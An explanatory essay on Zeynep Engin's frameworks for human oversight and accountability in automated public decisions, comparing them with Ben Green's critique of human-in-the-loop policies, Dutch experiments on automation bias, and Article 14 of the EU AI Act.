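# Zeynep Engin on human oversight and accountability in automated public decisions

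## Who is Zeynep Engin, and how did her subject move from data science to agentic AI?

Zeynep Engin is a computer scientist who studies algorithmic government, the use of algorithms and AI to support or carry out the work and decisions of public bodies. She wants governments to use these systems, but she also holds that people must keep real authority over public decisions and that someone must be accountable for them.

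Engin took a degree in mathematics at the University of Ankara and a master's in information engineering at City University London. According to OGRX's *Zeynep Engin*, a profile on a governance research site, she received her doctorate from Imperial College London in 2009 for work on locating patterns in images with a model of brain circuitry. She also worked on machine learning as a visiting scholar in Tokyo. She then turned to policy, and from 2010 to 2015 she was a director of the London Centre for Social Studies, where she convened meetings on social problems. She combined her technical and policy interests in Data for Policy, an initiative she founded, which held its first conference at Cambridge in 2015. Its original aim was "more efficient use of data in policy making processes".

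The conference has since grown to about 200 participants from 44 countries at its tenth edition, held in Barcelona in September 2026 under the theme "Governance of/with AI" (Data for Policy, 2026). It shares its peer review with *Data & Policy*, the Cambridge University Press journal that Engin also founded. She also co-founded and directs the Digital Statecraft Academy, her newest institution, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Zeynep Engin*. *The Digital Statecraft Manifesto v1.0* (Digital Statecraft Academy, 2025) set out the plan for the academy and its Cambridge fellowship. Engin therefore runs several of the venues where people debate her ideas, and one of her 2026 papers on agentic AI appeared in *Data & Policy*.

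### Advising and deciding

Someone who loses a job may claim a benefit. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) describes public services of this sort as chains of steps, in which officials may analyse documents, confirm identities and judge eligibility. Software can be used at any step. If it copies figures from payslips into a form, it saves typing. If it attaches a score, such as "probably ineligible", it advises the caseworker. If it refuses the claim and sends the letter before any official has opened the file, it has made an automated public decision in the plainest sense.

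The harder cases lie between advice and decision. Many governments keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. But if the caseworker has ninety files a day, cannot see where the score came from, and has to write a justification only when she departs from it, she will mostly approve. Her review is then nominal oversight, a formal step with little influence on the decision.

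Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, sort such arrangements by preposition. Government *through* algorithms uses software as a tool for defined tasks, such as processing taxes by fixed rules. Government *by* algorithms leaves much of the deciding to the system, as when a predictive policing platform allocates patrols and people only supervise. Government *with* algorithms is a partnership in which planners use a model of a policy's effects in their own deliberations. Government *of* algorithms means the rules for all of this, such as the EU's AI Act. The categories depend on who does the thinking rather than who signs off on the decision, so a tax program counts as a tool even though it may complete a case that no official ever sees, because people fixed its rules beforehand.

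### From useful tools to delegated power

Engin and Treleaven (2019), in *Algorithmic Government*, wrote for computer scientists. Philip Treleaven works at University College London, and the pair reviewed what they called data science technologies: AI, networked sensors and devices, big data with predictive analytics, and blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard for any one party to alter. AI was one item among several. What they thought new was how much public work these tools could reach. Engin and Treleaven listed chatbots for the public, "robo-advisors" for civil servants, online dispute resolution, and even statutes in the form of smart contracts, programs that execute themselves when their conditions hold. They expected a bigger effect in government than in any other sector, and their stated goal was to encourage computer scientists to help build the systems. (By 2025 blockchain had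 shrunk to a passing mention in her work.)

Five years later, Engin wrote *Frontier AI*, an essay about what officials could no longer follow, for the general readers of the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity concerned with poverty. It was out by 3 September 2024, when The Living Library, an online digest of governance research, listed it. Its reference to "recent global IT disruptions" is probably to the CrowdStrike outage of that July. The essay is part of a programme in which the foundation asked seven experts how far AI can improve public policymaking, as Ibison recalls in *An update on AI at JRF*.

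Engin's first argument is about evidence. Official statisticians used to design their data collection and apply established models. Even when the data were imperfect or subjective, methods such as Bayesian inference, which updates a belief by a fixed rule as data arrive, let them reach conclusions in steps that another expert could check. AI can now draw useful findings in real time from free-text feedback, social media and transaction records, but people cannot follow how it reaches them. Engin leaves open whether such findings still count as scientific evidence.

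This claim is fair for large AI models in 2024 but too broad for government automation in general, since many public systems still apply rules that anyone with the manual can check.

Her second argument is that a public body that automates with AI is "delegating aspects of human decision-making power". A factory robot saves effort by repeating a predictable task in a controlled setting, but AI in government, she writes, is more like an assistant who is sometimes brilliant and sometimes erratic. Instead of working on the problem themselves, officials start framing questions for a machine and checking that the results do no harm. Engin already expected software agents to deal with one another and with city infrastructure, so agentic AI was present in her work before it became her main subject.

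The factory comparison, though, mixes up two differences, that AI is unpredictable and that a public decision binds somebody. Even a perfectly predictable program exercises power over a claimant when it refuses a benefit claim. The second difference is more important to the argument, and she built on it later.

As a rough guide, she suggested that AI does well when the data are fairly objective and the goals are clear, as in medical diagnostics or transport, and badly when the data are questionable and the decision needs judgement, as in sentencing or hiring. Benefit claims can involve both kinds of decision, since last month's earnings are on record but fitness for work has to be judged. She also saw a conflict between personalised services and equal treatment. A state that fits its help to each person's circumstances can serve people better, but it also creates new room for favouritism,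 and two similar claimants who get different answers will want to know why. Engin did not resolve this conflict, but she doubted that governments could safely stand aside while private firms set the standard for personalised service.

In 2025 she spoke about the delegation problem at Camp Digital, a conference run by the design company Nexer Digital, in a talk called "The confidence game". Her main point, according to the abstract in Nexer Digital's *Dr Zeynep Engin*, is that labels such as "tool" and "agent", or "decision support" and "automation", do not fit real systems, because agency shifts gradually between people and algorithms while oversight lags behind. The caseworker with ninety files is an example, since nobody ever decided that the score should determine the outcome.

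### The four layers of the Algorithmic State Architecture

In March 2025, Engin, the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft, the statistician David Hand and Treleaven set out an architecture that covers everything beneath a single decision as well as the decision itself. They thought a joined-up account was missing, because researchers and ministries had treated infrastructure, data, algorithms and services as separate fields, each with its own rules. The architecture stacks these as four layers, and the last column below applies them to the benefit claim.

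| Layer | What it contains | In a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation (digital public infrastructure) | Identity, payment and data exchange systems | Confirms who the claimant is and carries the payment |
| Intelligence (data-for-policy) | Collection and analysis of data | Brings together records of earnings and household |
| Process (algorithmic government) | Decision support, automation, human oversight | Assesses eligibility or advises the caseworker |
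| Service (GovTech) | Public-facing services, often built with private firms | Provides the online form and the decision letter |

Each layer enables the one above it, and the needs of the service layer shape the infrastructure. Errors also pass up through the layers. If the data exchange drops a month of earnings records, the analysis is wrong, the eligibility check runs correctly on wrong figures, and the claimant gets a refusal. An overseer who watches only the eligibility model will see nothing wrong. The framework is most useful for accountability because it shows why a person at the last step may be unable to catch an error from the first. It does say that the process layer should hand unusual cases over to human operators, but that helps only if something marks the case as unusual.

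They then compare four countries, treating Estonia as the mature case. Its X-Road system lets separate government databases exchange records, and its unemployment insurance fund analyses over 100,000 client records to predict who will find work. Singapore reached a similar level through central direction and in-house expertise. India built a very strong foundation with Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, and payment services that handle over 10 billion transactions a month. But its agencies also adopted algorithms for distributing benefits without corresponding rules on transparency and oversight, and the authors point to failures that hurt vulnerable people. Britain runs well-designed public services on ageing, fragmented systems, which the government tried to fix in January 2025 by merging several digital units into one.

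Engin and colleagues seem to go too far in saying that the cases validate the framework. They chose countries that had already built across several layers and had detailed information available, so the sample includes no country that tried and gave up. They also did not measure outcomes in a common way, and much of the material on Estonia and Singapore comes from those governments' own websites.

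The cases also don't fully fit the theory. The authors conclude that success requires balanced development across layers, yet they say India gained significant value with strong bottom and top layers and a weak middle, and Britain improved its services well ahead of its infrastructure. The layers evidently depend on each other less than the stack suggests, which the authors partly allow for when they describe links between non-adjacent layers. The comparison can show that countries build the layers in different orders and get stuck in different places, but it shows very little about oversight. The authors report that human oversight is in place in Estonia, but give no figures on how often an official there overrules a system.

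### Digital statecraft in 2026

By 2026 her subject was agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and acts over several steps towards a goal with little human direction. She proposed her Human-AI Governance framework, and dimensional governance with Hand, to track authority as such systems change. The broadest statement of her position is *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published that July by seventeen authors, some of them serving officials. It argues that the growing number of AI rules and standards leaves out the prior question of who has the ability and the legitimacy to govern digital systems at all.

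Digital statecraft is their name for governing well under these conditions. Statecraft *over* digital systems is the state's authority over the technology, as when a regulator demands that a platform disclose how it ranks news. Statecraft *with* digital systems is the state's own use of them to govern, as when a welfare department runs an eligibility model. Both require the practical ability to use, understand, inspect and correct the systems. Both also require legitimacy, a basis on which those in charge can justify their authority and answer for it. A government may succeed at one kind of statecraft and fail at the other, and in their view, one that controls the platforms while running opaque systems on its own citizens has only centralised the problem.

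The border between "over" and "with" is less clear than they suggest. In their example, a fraud-detection system from a private supplier falls under "over", and moves to "with" once the state builds and runs its own. But a department that relies on a bought system to stop someone's payments is already governing with it, and the claimant has the same complaint against the department whether it bought the system or built it.

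Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of their illustrations. Officials gradually removed human review from automated debt notices to welfare recipients, hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The central calculation spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, which a recipient could have reproduced on paper. Such harm therefore does not require logic that people cannot follow, which troubled Engin in 2024, and the later emphasis on who answers for a decision fits the case better.

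That emphasis may have sharpened quite late. The February summary of The Digital Statecraft Academy's *The 10 Principles of Digital Statecraft* (2026), a workshop presentation, included digital autonomy and alignment with international standards. The ten principles of July include neither by name, but they do include "accountable and traceable authority". But the February summary lists only nine ideas, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

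Agentic AI matters to Engin and colleagues because it begins to resemble judgement. Older software followed steps that someone had written down, whereas an agent adapts to circumstances, and they see statecraft as resting on this kind of practical wisdom. They argue that some decisions must stay with people however capable the systems become, because public authority needs a person who bears responsibility and whom others can sanction or remove. They do not argue that machines lack practical wisdom. For the decisions reserved to people, writing the rules in advance no longer counts as making the decision, which is a stricter test than the 2025 one that classed tax software as a tool. They describe the paper as conceptual and use no empirical data.

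Engin continued to see value in automation as her subject changed. In 2024 she called the prospect of better evidence and foresight "too promising to ignore", and in 2026 she and her co-authors wrote that a state fails its public when it declines a system that would materially improve people's lives. She and her co-authors, who included Treleaven in 2019, 2025 and 2026, also kept calling for technical competence close to government. In 2019 they appealed to computer scientists, and in 2025 they recommended that governments build their own expertise and rely less on vendors. By 2026 they considered this competence necessary for control, arguing that a public body that cannot test a supplier's claims when it buys a system has lost the ability to govern it before anyone switches it on.

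## What work does she leave to civil servants, and can they oversee the tools?

The full title of the 2019 review names two aims, automating public services and supporting civil servants, and the systems that Engin and Treleaven listed fall roughly into those two groups. To automate services, software would run the chatbots, check compliance with regulations, keep public records and manage national infrastructure in real time. The "robo-advisors" for civil servants are named after financial software that recommends investments to customers. An advisor leaves the decision to the person it advises, so in this half of the plan officials would still decide, but with better help. Statutes that execute themselves fit this arrangement less well, because they would run without consulting an official. The review is now out of date as a survey of technology, since general-purpose language models do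 much of what it assigned to separate chatbots, assistants and advisors. Its division of labour between software and officials has lasted longer, and Engin later made it more exact.

### One service, four relations

In *Towards Human-Centric Algorithmic Governance* (2022), Engin observed that elections, hierarchies and bureaucracies had hardly changed while nearly everything around them went digital. Since then she has used four relations (government through, by, with and of algorithms) to describe how the work inside those bureaucracies might change. Any of the four could apply to a council that allocates social housing.

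If the council governs *through* algorithms, software adds up points for overcrowding and illness under published rules. The housing officer checks the documents, decides whether a condition counts as a medical need, and makes the offer. The council deliberately limits what the software does, even when the technology could do more. If the council governs *by* algorithms, a system predicts which households will keep up a tenancy, ranks the waiting list and sends out offers overnight. The officer supervises by reviewing what the system proposes, and no longer works out the answer herself.

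Under government *with* algorithms, an official uses a model while thinking through a decision. She might ask what happens to waiting times if families in hostels go first, compare the answer with what she knows about a particular family, and debate it with colleagues. In 2025, Engin and colleagues mentioned several ways to organise such a partnership, including fixed checkpoints at which people validate the analysis and rules that shift the decision between person and machine depending on context. Under government *of* algorithms, officials instead decide what data the ranking may use and who hears an appeal, or carry out the kind of impact assessment that Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires.

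Engin and colleagues place all four on one spectrum of agency, but the last doesn't belong there. The council needs rules for its software whether the software counts points or sends the offers. The other three do form a spectrum, and a council can slide along it without buying anything new. Give the officer half an hour per household and the power to reorder the list, and the ranking is part of a partnership. Give her five minutes and a form to fill in whenever she disagrees, and the same ranking governs. (In the 2026 paper on digital statecraft, "with" has widened to cover all three.)

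### Framing the question and checking for harm

Officials who use AI this way turn to what Engin, in her 2024 essay, called "asking the right questions in machine-executable forms", and then check the results for harm. Where many software agents operate, officials would also have to recognise and respond to actions that the software starts.

The first of these tasks is bigger than it sounds. A machine can't answer "Who needs a home most?" until somebody replaces the question with a quantity, such as months on the list, nights in a hostel or predicted risk of eviction, and each of these puts a different family first. An official who picks the quantity therefore has more power than one who decides a single case, and fewer people will notice her using it. Engin thinks automation helps here by forcing institutions to face the bias already present in their decisions. That seems partly right. A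 council that has to write down its criteria can no longer leave them to habit, but the criteria it writes down may still be bad.

Checking for harm is harder than the essay suggests. The housing officer sees the offers that went out, but not the family that the system wrongly ranked fortieth, which received no letter and may never complain. She also gets less practice at recognising wrong decisions once she stops making decisions herself. By Engin's own rough guide, AI does worst in cases that need judgement, so delegating those cases weakens the officer's skill where it is needed most.

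### How review becomes nominal

*Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that in many current systems people keep a nominal duty of oversight "without real operational influence". The causes it gives are volume, opacity and speed. Content moderators may have to approve whatever the software flags, but their review is superficial because there is too much material and they cannot see why it was flagged. In high-frequency trading and self-driving vehicles, the system acts before a person can intervene.

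In a public office, the volume of cases is probably the biggest obstacle to oversight. A caseworker with ninety files and a seven-and-a-half-hour day has five minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm a date of birth, but not to work out why a claim scored badly. If the score comes without reasons, even an hour might not be enough. Speed matters less, because few benefit or housing decisions have to be made in milliseconds, and Engin and Hand take their examples of speed from outside public administration.

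The 2026 definition adds a fourth cause. Engin and colleagues consider oversight nominal when the reviewer lacks "the capacity or authority" to contest an output. A caseworker may know that a score is wrong and still have no power to set it aside. Engin and colleagues extend this concern to whole institutions. In their view, a parliament that examines an algorithmic system once a session is reviewing a historical record, because the system keeps changing and making decisions between reviews.

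They also claim that oversight in bail, immigration, welfare and child protection is "increasingly nominal". Their paper has no data, so it cannot establish a trend. Their example is Robodebt, where nobody checked the decisions, which is a different failure from having a reviewer who checks them but has no influence.

### What reviewers do with advice

Better evidence about the rules comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. They are proposed and enacted laws, official guidance, and the manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and one for screening reports of child neglect. Green coded each document by its central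 principle.

Twenty of the 41, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. The best known is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Other documents ask for more. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State demands "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition. Legislators hope in this way to combine the consistency of an algorithm with an official's attention to the individual case. (The two pull against each other, since every departure from the algorithm's answer gives up some consistency.)

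Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight. First, the vast majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Second, the policies let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame rather than the vendor or the managers who chose the system. Green also noticed that when policymakers cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually express doubts about that work, particularly about over-reliance, so some of them evidently know that the safeguard is weak.

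Green's survey supports Engin's suspicion of the human in the loop, but it doesn't measure how often oversight is nominal. It covers what 41 policies require, not what happens in offices, so it can't show how often a caseworker overrules a score. Green also chose some of the documents because the tools were notorious.

Engin and Hand support their claim about nominal oversight by citing *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. The experiments looked for two biases. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice despite warning signs from other sources. Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

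In the first experiment, 605 participants received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence they had. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

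Only the third experiment used civil servants, 1,345 of them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They ran the experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible but which the experiment could not test.

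These results don't refute the idea of nominal oversight, but they only weakly support Engin and Hand's statement about what happens in "many contemporary systems". None of the three experiments studied a deployed system or put participants under the pressure of volume or speed that Engin and Hand blame. The main finding on over-reliance is a null result, though a narrow one, because the experiments compared advice from experts with advice from algorithms. People who defer equally to both would produce the same result.

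*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) reports a Dutch experiment whose findings are consistent with the stereotype result. Serving police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and adding an explanation had no effect on their trust. An officer like this can catch a bad recommendation that strikes him as odd, but he will also accept a bad one that matches his prejudices and overrule a fair one that doesn't. The lack of effect from explanations casts doubt on the expectation that transparency will repair oversight, although the finding concerns officers' trust in recommendations rather than their ability to spot errors.

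Engin's concept of nominal oversight describes a reviewer with no influence, but the reviewers in these experiments had plenty, and some used it badly. More time and authority would help the caseworker with ninety files, but they might only give a prejudiced reviewer more opportunity to discriminate. Green's conclusion that people perform oversight unreliably covers both failures and is better supported than Engin and Hand's.

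### Justify first, or adjust in use

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution, without abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing. It could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, no matter who supervises it. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to provide evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

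Engin and Hand place most of the work after a system is in use. In their hospital example, regular audits record how often clinicians override a diagnostic system, how the system responds to unexpected inputs, and how responsibility passes between technical and medical staff. If overrides become rare, the system may have acquired an authority that nobody gave it, and oversight should change. Once people can no longer check every output, the hospital should move to statistical auditing and better handling of exceptions. The 2026 paper proposes institutions based on this idea, in which machines monitor continuously and flag the cases that need human judgement.

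The override rate is worth recording, but it's easy to misread. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. One officer overrides those 50, while another overrides 50 at random and catches two or three of the errors. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent. A low rate is also ambiguous, since it may mean that reviewers have given up checking, that the system is good, or, as with the Dutch police, that its advice matches what they already believed. To distinguish these explanations, an agency would need to have officials decide a sample of cases without seeing the advice, or plant some errors deliberately. It would also need to compare overrides between groups of claimants, because an average can hide selective adherence. Engin and Hand concede that validated measures are still future work.

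Green's scheme has the opposite weakness, because an approval is based on the system and the office as they were at the time. Engin and Hand point out that developers keep updating AI systems, so one approved in a certain configuration may behave quite differently later. Offices change too, and a pilot in which each reviewer had twenty files is weak evidence of how the same reviewers would perform with ninety.

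The two remedies would have caught different parts of Robodebt. Green's rule would have required officials to publicly defend the averaging of annual income before they sent any notices. Human review was gradually removed while the system was in use, and an audit of the kind Engin and Hand describe should have detected that.

By 2026 Engin had moved some way towards Green's position. She and her co-authors want public bodies to write requirements for inspection and challenge into procurement, and designers to build them in from the outset. But they do not propose a public approval step like Green's, and they acknowledge that even a well-designed institution depends on a culture in which people are willing to contest the machine, which they do not specify further. Green would make the agency show that its reviewers do contest the machine, and do so well, before anyone's benefit depends on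 them. This seems the better starting rule for decisions that can stop a person's income, because while an agency collects evidence on a live system, its mistakes harm claimants. Continued approval could then depend on Engin and Hand's audits, but that would require a rule for how bad a result must be before the agency has to switch the system off, which they do not spell out.

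## How would she track who decides and who is accountable?

The hospital audits that Engin and Hand recommend are part of a larger proposal they call dimensional governance. Regulators would place AI systems on continuous scales and set adjustable thresholds on those scales, and an organisation would change its kind of oversight when a system crossed a threshold. The scales come from Engin's Human-AI Governance framework (HAIG), which describes how people and AI share authority, autonomy and accountability. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, calls her approach "trust-utility", meaning that governance should let people rely on AI where that is useful, as well as limit the harm it can do.

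### What fixed categories miss

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four risk tiers. It bans some uses, imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from limited-risk ones such as chatbots, and leaves the rest alone. The label "human in the loop" sorts systems into only two categories, depending on whether a person has to approve the output.

Engin and Hand object partly because risk depends on use. A language model has little authority when a researcher asks it for background information, but a great deal when it removes posts from a platform. Engin acknowledges that the AI Act takes some account of this by classifying applications rather than the underlying technology. But systems in the same tier can differ widely, as she shows by comparing two high-risk systems. Diagnostic software analyses scans with little help but leaves the diagnosis to a physician, while recruitment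 software works from explicit criteria but has more influence over which candidates go forward.

Their objection about time is stronger. When the hospital's clinicians have almost stopped overriding their diagnostic system, the hospital still has the accountability arrangements it designed for a system that only gave advice. The risk tier is the same, and there is still literally a "human in the loop", as there was with the caseworker who had ninety files. Software updates after approval can also make a tier out of date.

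### Three scales and a dispatch room

HAIG and dimensional governance use the same three dimensions. Decision authority is the power to decide, which a person, a system or both may hold. Process autonomy is how far a system operates without human intervention. Accountability configuration is how responsibility for decisions and outcomes is distributed, including explanation and redress.

Authority is separate from autonomy. A bank's fraud detector has high autonomy if it runs all night with nobody watching, but low authority if it only flags suspicious payments for staff to examine. If the bank lets it decline payments, its authority rises while its autonomy stays about the same, and Engin and Hand would require stronger safeguards.

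They use emergency dispatch as an example of a system that shifts on all three dimensions. With some invented details, the shift might look like this:

| Dimension | In the first month | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | The system suggests an ambulance and a dispatcher chooses | The system assigns the ambulance unless a dispatcher objects |
| Process autonomy | A dispatcher starts each search | The system reads incoming calls and redirects vehicles by itself |
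| Accountability configuration | The dispatcher answers for the choice | The dispatcher, the managers and the supplier each answer for a part |

Each step could be sensible. Removing a confirmation click, for example, saves seconds that matter to someone who has stopped breathing. But after two years of such steps, a family that asks why the ambulance went elsewhere may find that each of three parties says another was responsible. A regulator who looked only at the risk tier would have seen no change.

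Engin and Hand would build a score for each dimension from several components. The autonomy score would include the share of decisions the system makes without approval, the range of actions open to it, and its capacity to modify itself. Regulators could then define acceptable zones on each scale for each field. They might allow a medical triage system high autonomy, for instance, as long as a person must review its decisions. The organisation would keep measuring the system in use, and would review it or change the oversight when a score nears a threshold. A system can also move back towards human control. Engin notes that several large platforms automated content moderation, then brought people back after wrongly flagged posts had damaged trust.

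### The four trust thresholds

A trust threshold is a point on the scales beyond which a different kind of oversight is needed. Engin names four primary thresholds.

A system crosses the *verification to delegation* threshold when people stop checking every output and start checking samples. Engin's example is a tax authority that once reviewed every automated assessment and now audits a selection. The authority needs a statistically valid way to draw the sample, a standard of performance that justifies checking so few, and triggers that send unusual cases to full review. The threshold depends on the field, with healthcare keeping full checks for longer than finance. It also depends on staffing, which Engin doesn't stress, because an office that dismisses half its reviewers can cross the threshold without changing its software.

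At the *process to outcome* threshold, people can no longer fully follow how the system works, so they have to judge it by its results. Engin's example is a court that replaces explainable rules with a statistical model to support judges' decisions. Overseers then rely on outcome tests, bias audits, and counterfactual tests, in which an auditor changes one fact in a case to see whether the answer changes. Judging a system by its results works best where someone eventually learns the right answer, but a court that keeps a defendant in custody never learns whether he would have returned for trial. A good average record also doesn't give an explanation to someone whose case the system got wrong.

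The *information to authority* threshold separates systems that inform a decision from those that make it. Engin wants clear limits on what the system may decide, regular audits of its decisions, and people who can intervene effectively. With Hand, she also calls for stronger powers to override and formal rules on who is accountable. She says this is the threshold where organisations most often turn back after a failure.

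Finally, systems cross the *individual to collective* threshold when they begin to interact, so that testing each one alone is no longer enough. Engin's example is a city where software for transport, energy and emergency services starts to coordinate. Similarly, in a benefits agency, one program could flag a mismatched address, another could suspend the payment because of the flag, and a third could treat the resulting missed rent as a sign of financial risk, even though each worked as its designers intended. Engin would test such systems together, monitor how they interact, and decide beforehand who is responsible for their combined results.

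### What a sample can find

Suppose a benefits office moves from verification to delegation. Its software makes 10,000 decisions a week, and staff can review 500 of them, picked at random. If 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, each to the claimant's disadvantage, 200 people are wronged. Staff review a twentieth of the decisions, so they should expect to find 10 of the errors. The other 190 people get a wrong decision that no official has looked at.

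The sample measures the error rate quite well. Ten errors in 500 decisions give an estimated rate of 2 per cent, with a margin of roughly 1.2 percentage points either way. After ten weeks the staff have reviewed 5,000 decisions and the margin has shrunk to about 0.4 points, but they have found only about 100 of the 2,000 wronged claimants. More weeks of sampling would make the estimate more precise, but the staff would still find only one in twenty of the people wronged. To find half of them by random checks, the office would have to review half of all its decisions.

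These figures also assume that reviewers recognise every error they see, which is optimistic given how people review algorithmic advice. If they miss half, they find 5 errors and report a rate of 1 per cent, and the office may conclude that it can safely check even less.

The exception triggers that Engin asks for could help a good deal. If 150 of the 200 errors fall among 1,000 claimants with irregular earnings, staff who spend all 500 reviews on that group can expect to find 75 errors, but they can no longer estimate the error rate for everyone else. A mixture of random and targeted reviews would be better. The office can also look for shared causes. If eight of the ten errors come from one missing month of earnings data, it can search its records for everyone with the same gap and correct their claims. An error with no common cause will usually be found only if the claimant notices it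 and can get someone to reconsider, so sampling cannot replace a right of appeal.

### Article 14 and the EU AI Act

Engin would keep the AI Act's tiers. An organisation would first identify its system's tier, then use the three dimensions to decide what oversight the system needs within that tier. She places most high-risk systems around the threshold between verification and delegation, but short of the one where a system moves from providing information to exercising authority.

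Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and Engin proposes that oversight be fitted to the thresholds "rather than uniformly applied". For example, an office near the verification-to-delegation threshold would need sound sampling, while one near the process-to-outcome threshold would need ways to test results. The complaint about uniformity is overstated, because the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* already requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It also requires that overseers be able to override an output or stop the system, and that the system's design help them stay aware of automation bias.

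HAIG could still add two things to Article 14. The article names autonomy but not decision authority, so it does not explicitly require providers to strengthen oversight when officials start to defer to the system. It also has the provider identify oversight measures before the system goes on the market, whereas Engin is most concerned with what happens afterwards. The Act also covers that later period. Providers must keep a post-market monitoring system and plan, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains, and the Commission must issue guidance with a template by September 2027. That template would be a natural place to request some of the measurements that Engin and Hand want, such as how often officials override the system.

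The two approaches conflict in one case, remote biometric identification. Article 14 forbids the user from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If there were too many matches to check, the threshold approach would favour checking a sample, whereas the law would require the user to find more people or act on fewer matches. The law's approach is better for a decision that can lead to a wrongful accusation.

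None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems of the kinds listed in Annex III, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits. They apply to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. There is therefore no record yet of how Article 14 works in practice, and the claim that HAIG would improve on it is a comparison of two designs.

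### From phases to configurations

Engin's March 2026 version of HAIG changes how readers should understand its scales. In 2025 she attached them to four phases of AI development: rule-based systems, advanced machine learning, foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and networks of interacting agents. Even then, she wrote that organisations sometimes move backwards, as when hospitals scaled back automated sepsis alerts because staff were tired of them. But she labelled the phases from "early" to "advanced" and "complex", and spoke of systems progressing along the scales, so readers could easily conclude that a modern office should be near the far end.

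The March 2026 version describes "capability configurations" instead of stages, and warns against treating greater autonomy as the natural next step. Better technology widens the range of authority that an organisation *could* hand over, but the organisation should decide deliberately how much to hand over. Engin also advises caution for a practical reason: institutions that adopt new kinds of AI out of sequence can't draw on experience with the earlier kinds. For example, a benefits office that goes straight from a printed rulebook to AI agents has never had to run a sampling audit.

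This improvement matters most for the invented office with 500 reviews and 10,000 decisions. Under the 2025 version, the office has crossed a threshold and should get better at sampling. The later version gives it reason to ask whether it should automate fewer decisions or hire more reviewers. Some of the older view remains, however, as the abstract of the April 2026 revision still describes how AI systems "evolve from tools to partners".

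### Can anyone measure authority?

Engin and Hand concede that authority, autonomy and accountability can't be measured like height or weight. But they argue that regulators already rely on constructed measures, such as gross domestic product, inflation and unemployment, which all combine many components. Credit scoring also grew from rough proposals into working systems. Hand has written a book on measurement theory, and he and Engin think the remaining difficulties can be dealt with by refining the measures.

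The reply shows that such measures are possible in principle, but the ones Engin and Hand suggest have problems. They suggest measuring authority by the allocation of decision rights, the ability to override, final approval and control of resources. When clinicians gradually stop overriding a system, all four can stay the same on paper, so the score might not detect the drift that motivates the proposal. For autonomy, they suggest adapting the Autonomy Preference Index, a 1989 healthcare questionnaire that measures how much say and information patients want, which is very different from how independently a machine operates.

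Combining the components is harder still. Economists can add cars to haircuts because both have prices, but regulators have no common unit for traceability and redress. A benefits system with perfect logs and no appeals could get the same accountability score as one with poor logs and quick appeals, though claimants would prefer the second. Regulators would probably do better to set limits on each component than to calculate a total.

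*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), which comes from outside Engin's work, tries to tie authority to evidence. Its formal policy sets how much influence an AI recommendation should have relative to an independently validated reference process. The policy accounts for how reliable the AI has proved, how uncertain the organisation is about the situation, and how serious the consequences of acting on a mistaken belief would be. The AI's reported confidence is only one input, which is sensible because a system can report high confidence and be wrong. But the policy sets the authority an organisation intends to give, while Engin and Hand are worried about authority that shifts without anyone intending it. A benefits office may also have no validated process to compare against.

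### Are the dimensions independent?

The March 2026 version calls the three dimensions orthogonal, meaning that a system's position on one doesn't fix its position on the others. Engin's 2025 sector comparison supports this. In it, financial technology firms tend to automate the process but keep people in charge of decisions, while regulatory bodies delegate routine decisions but control the process tightly. Engin placed the sectors herself rather than measuring their positions. Still, the bank's fraud detector shows that a system's levels of authority and autonomy can differ.

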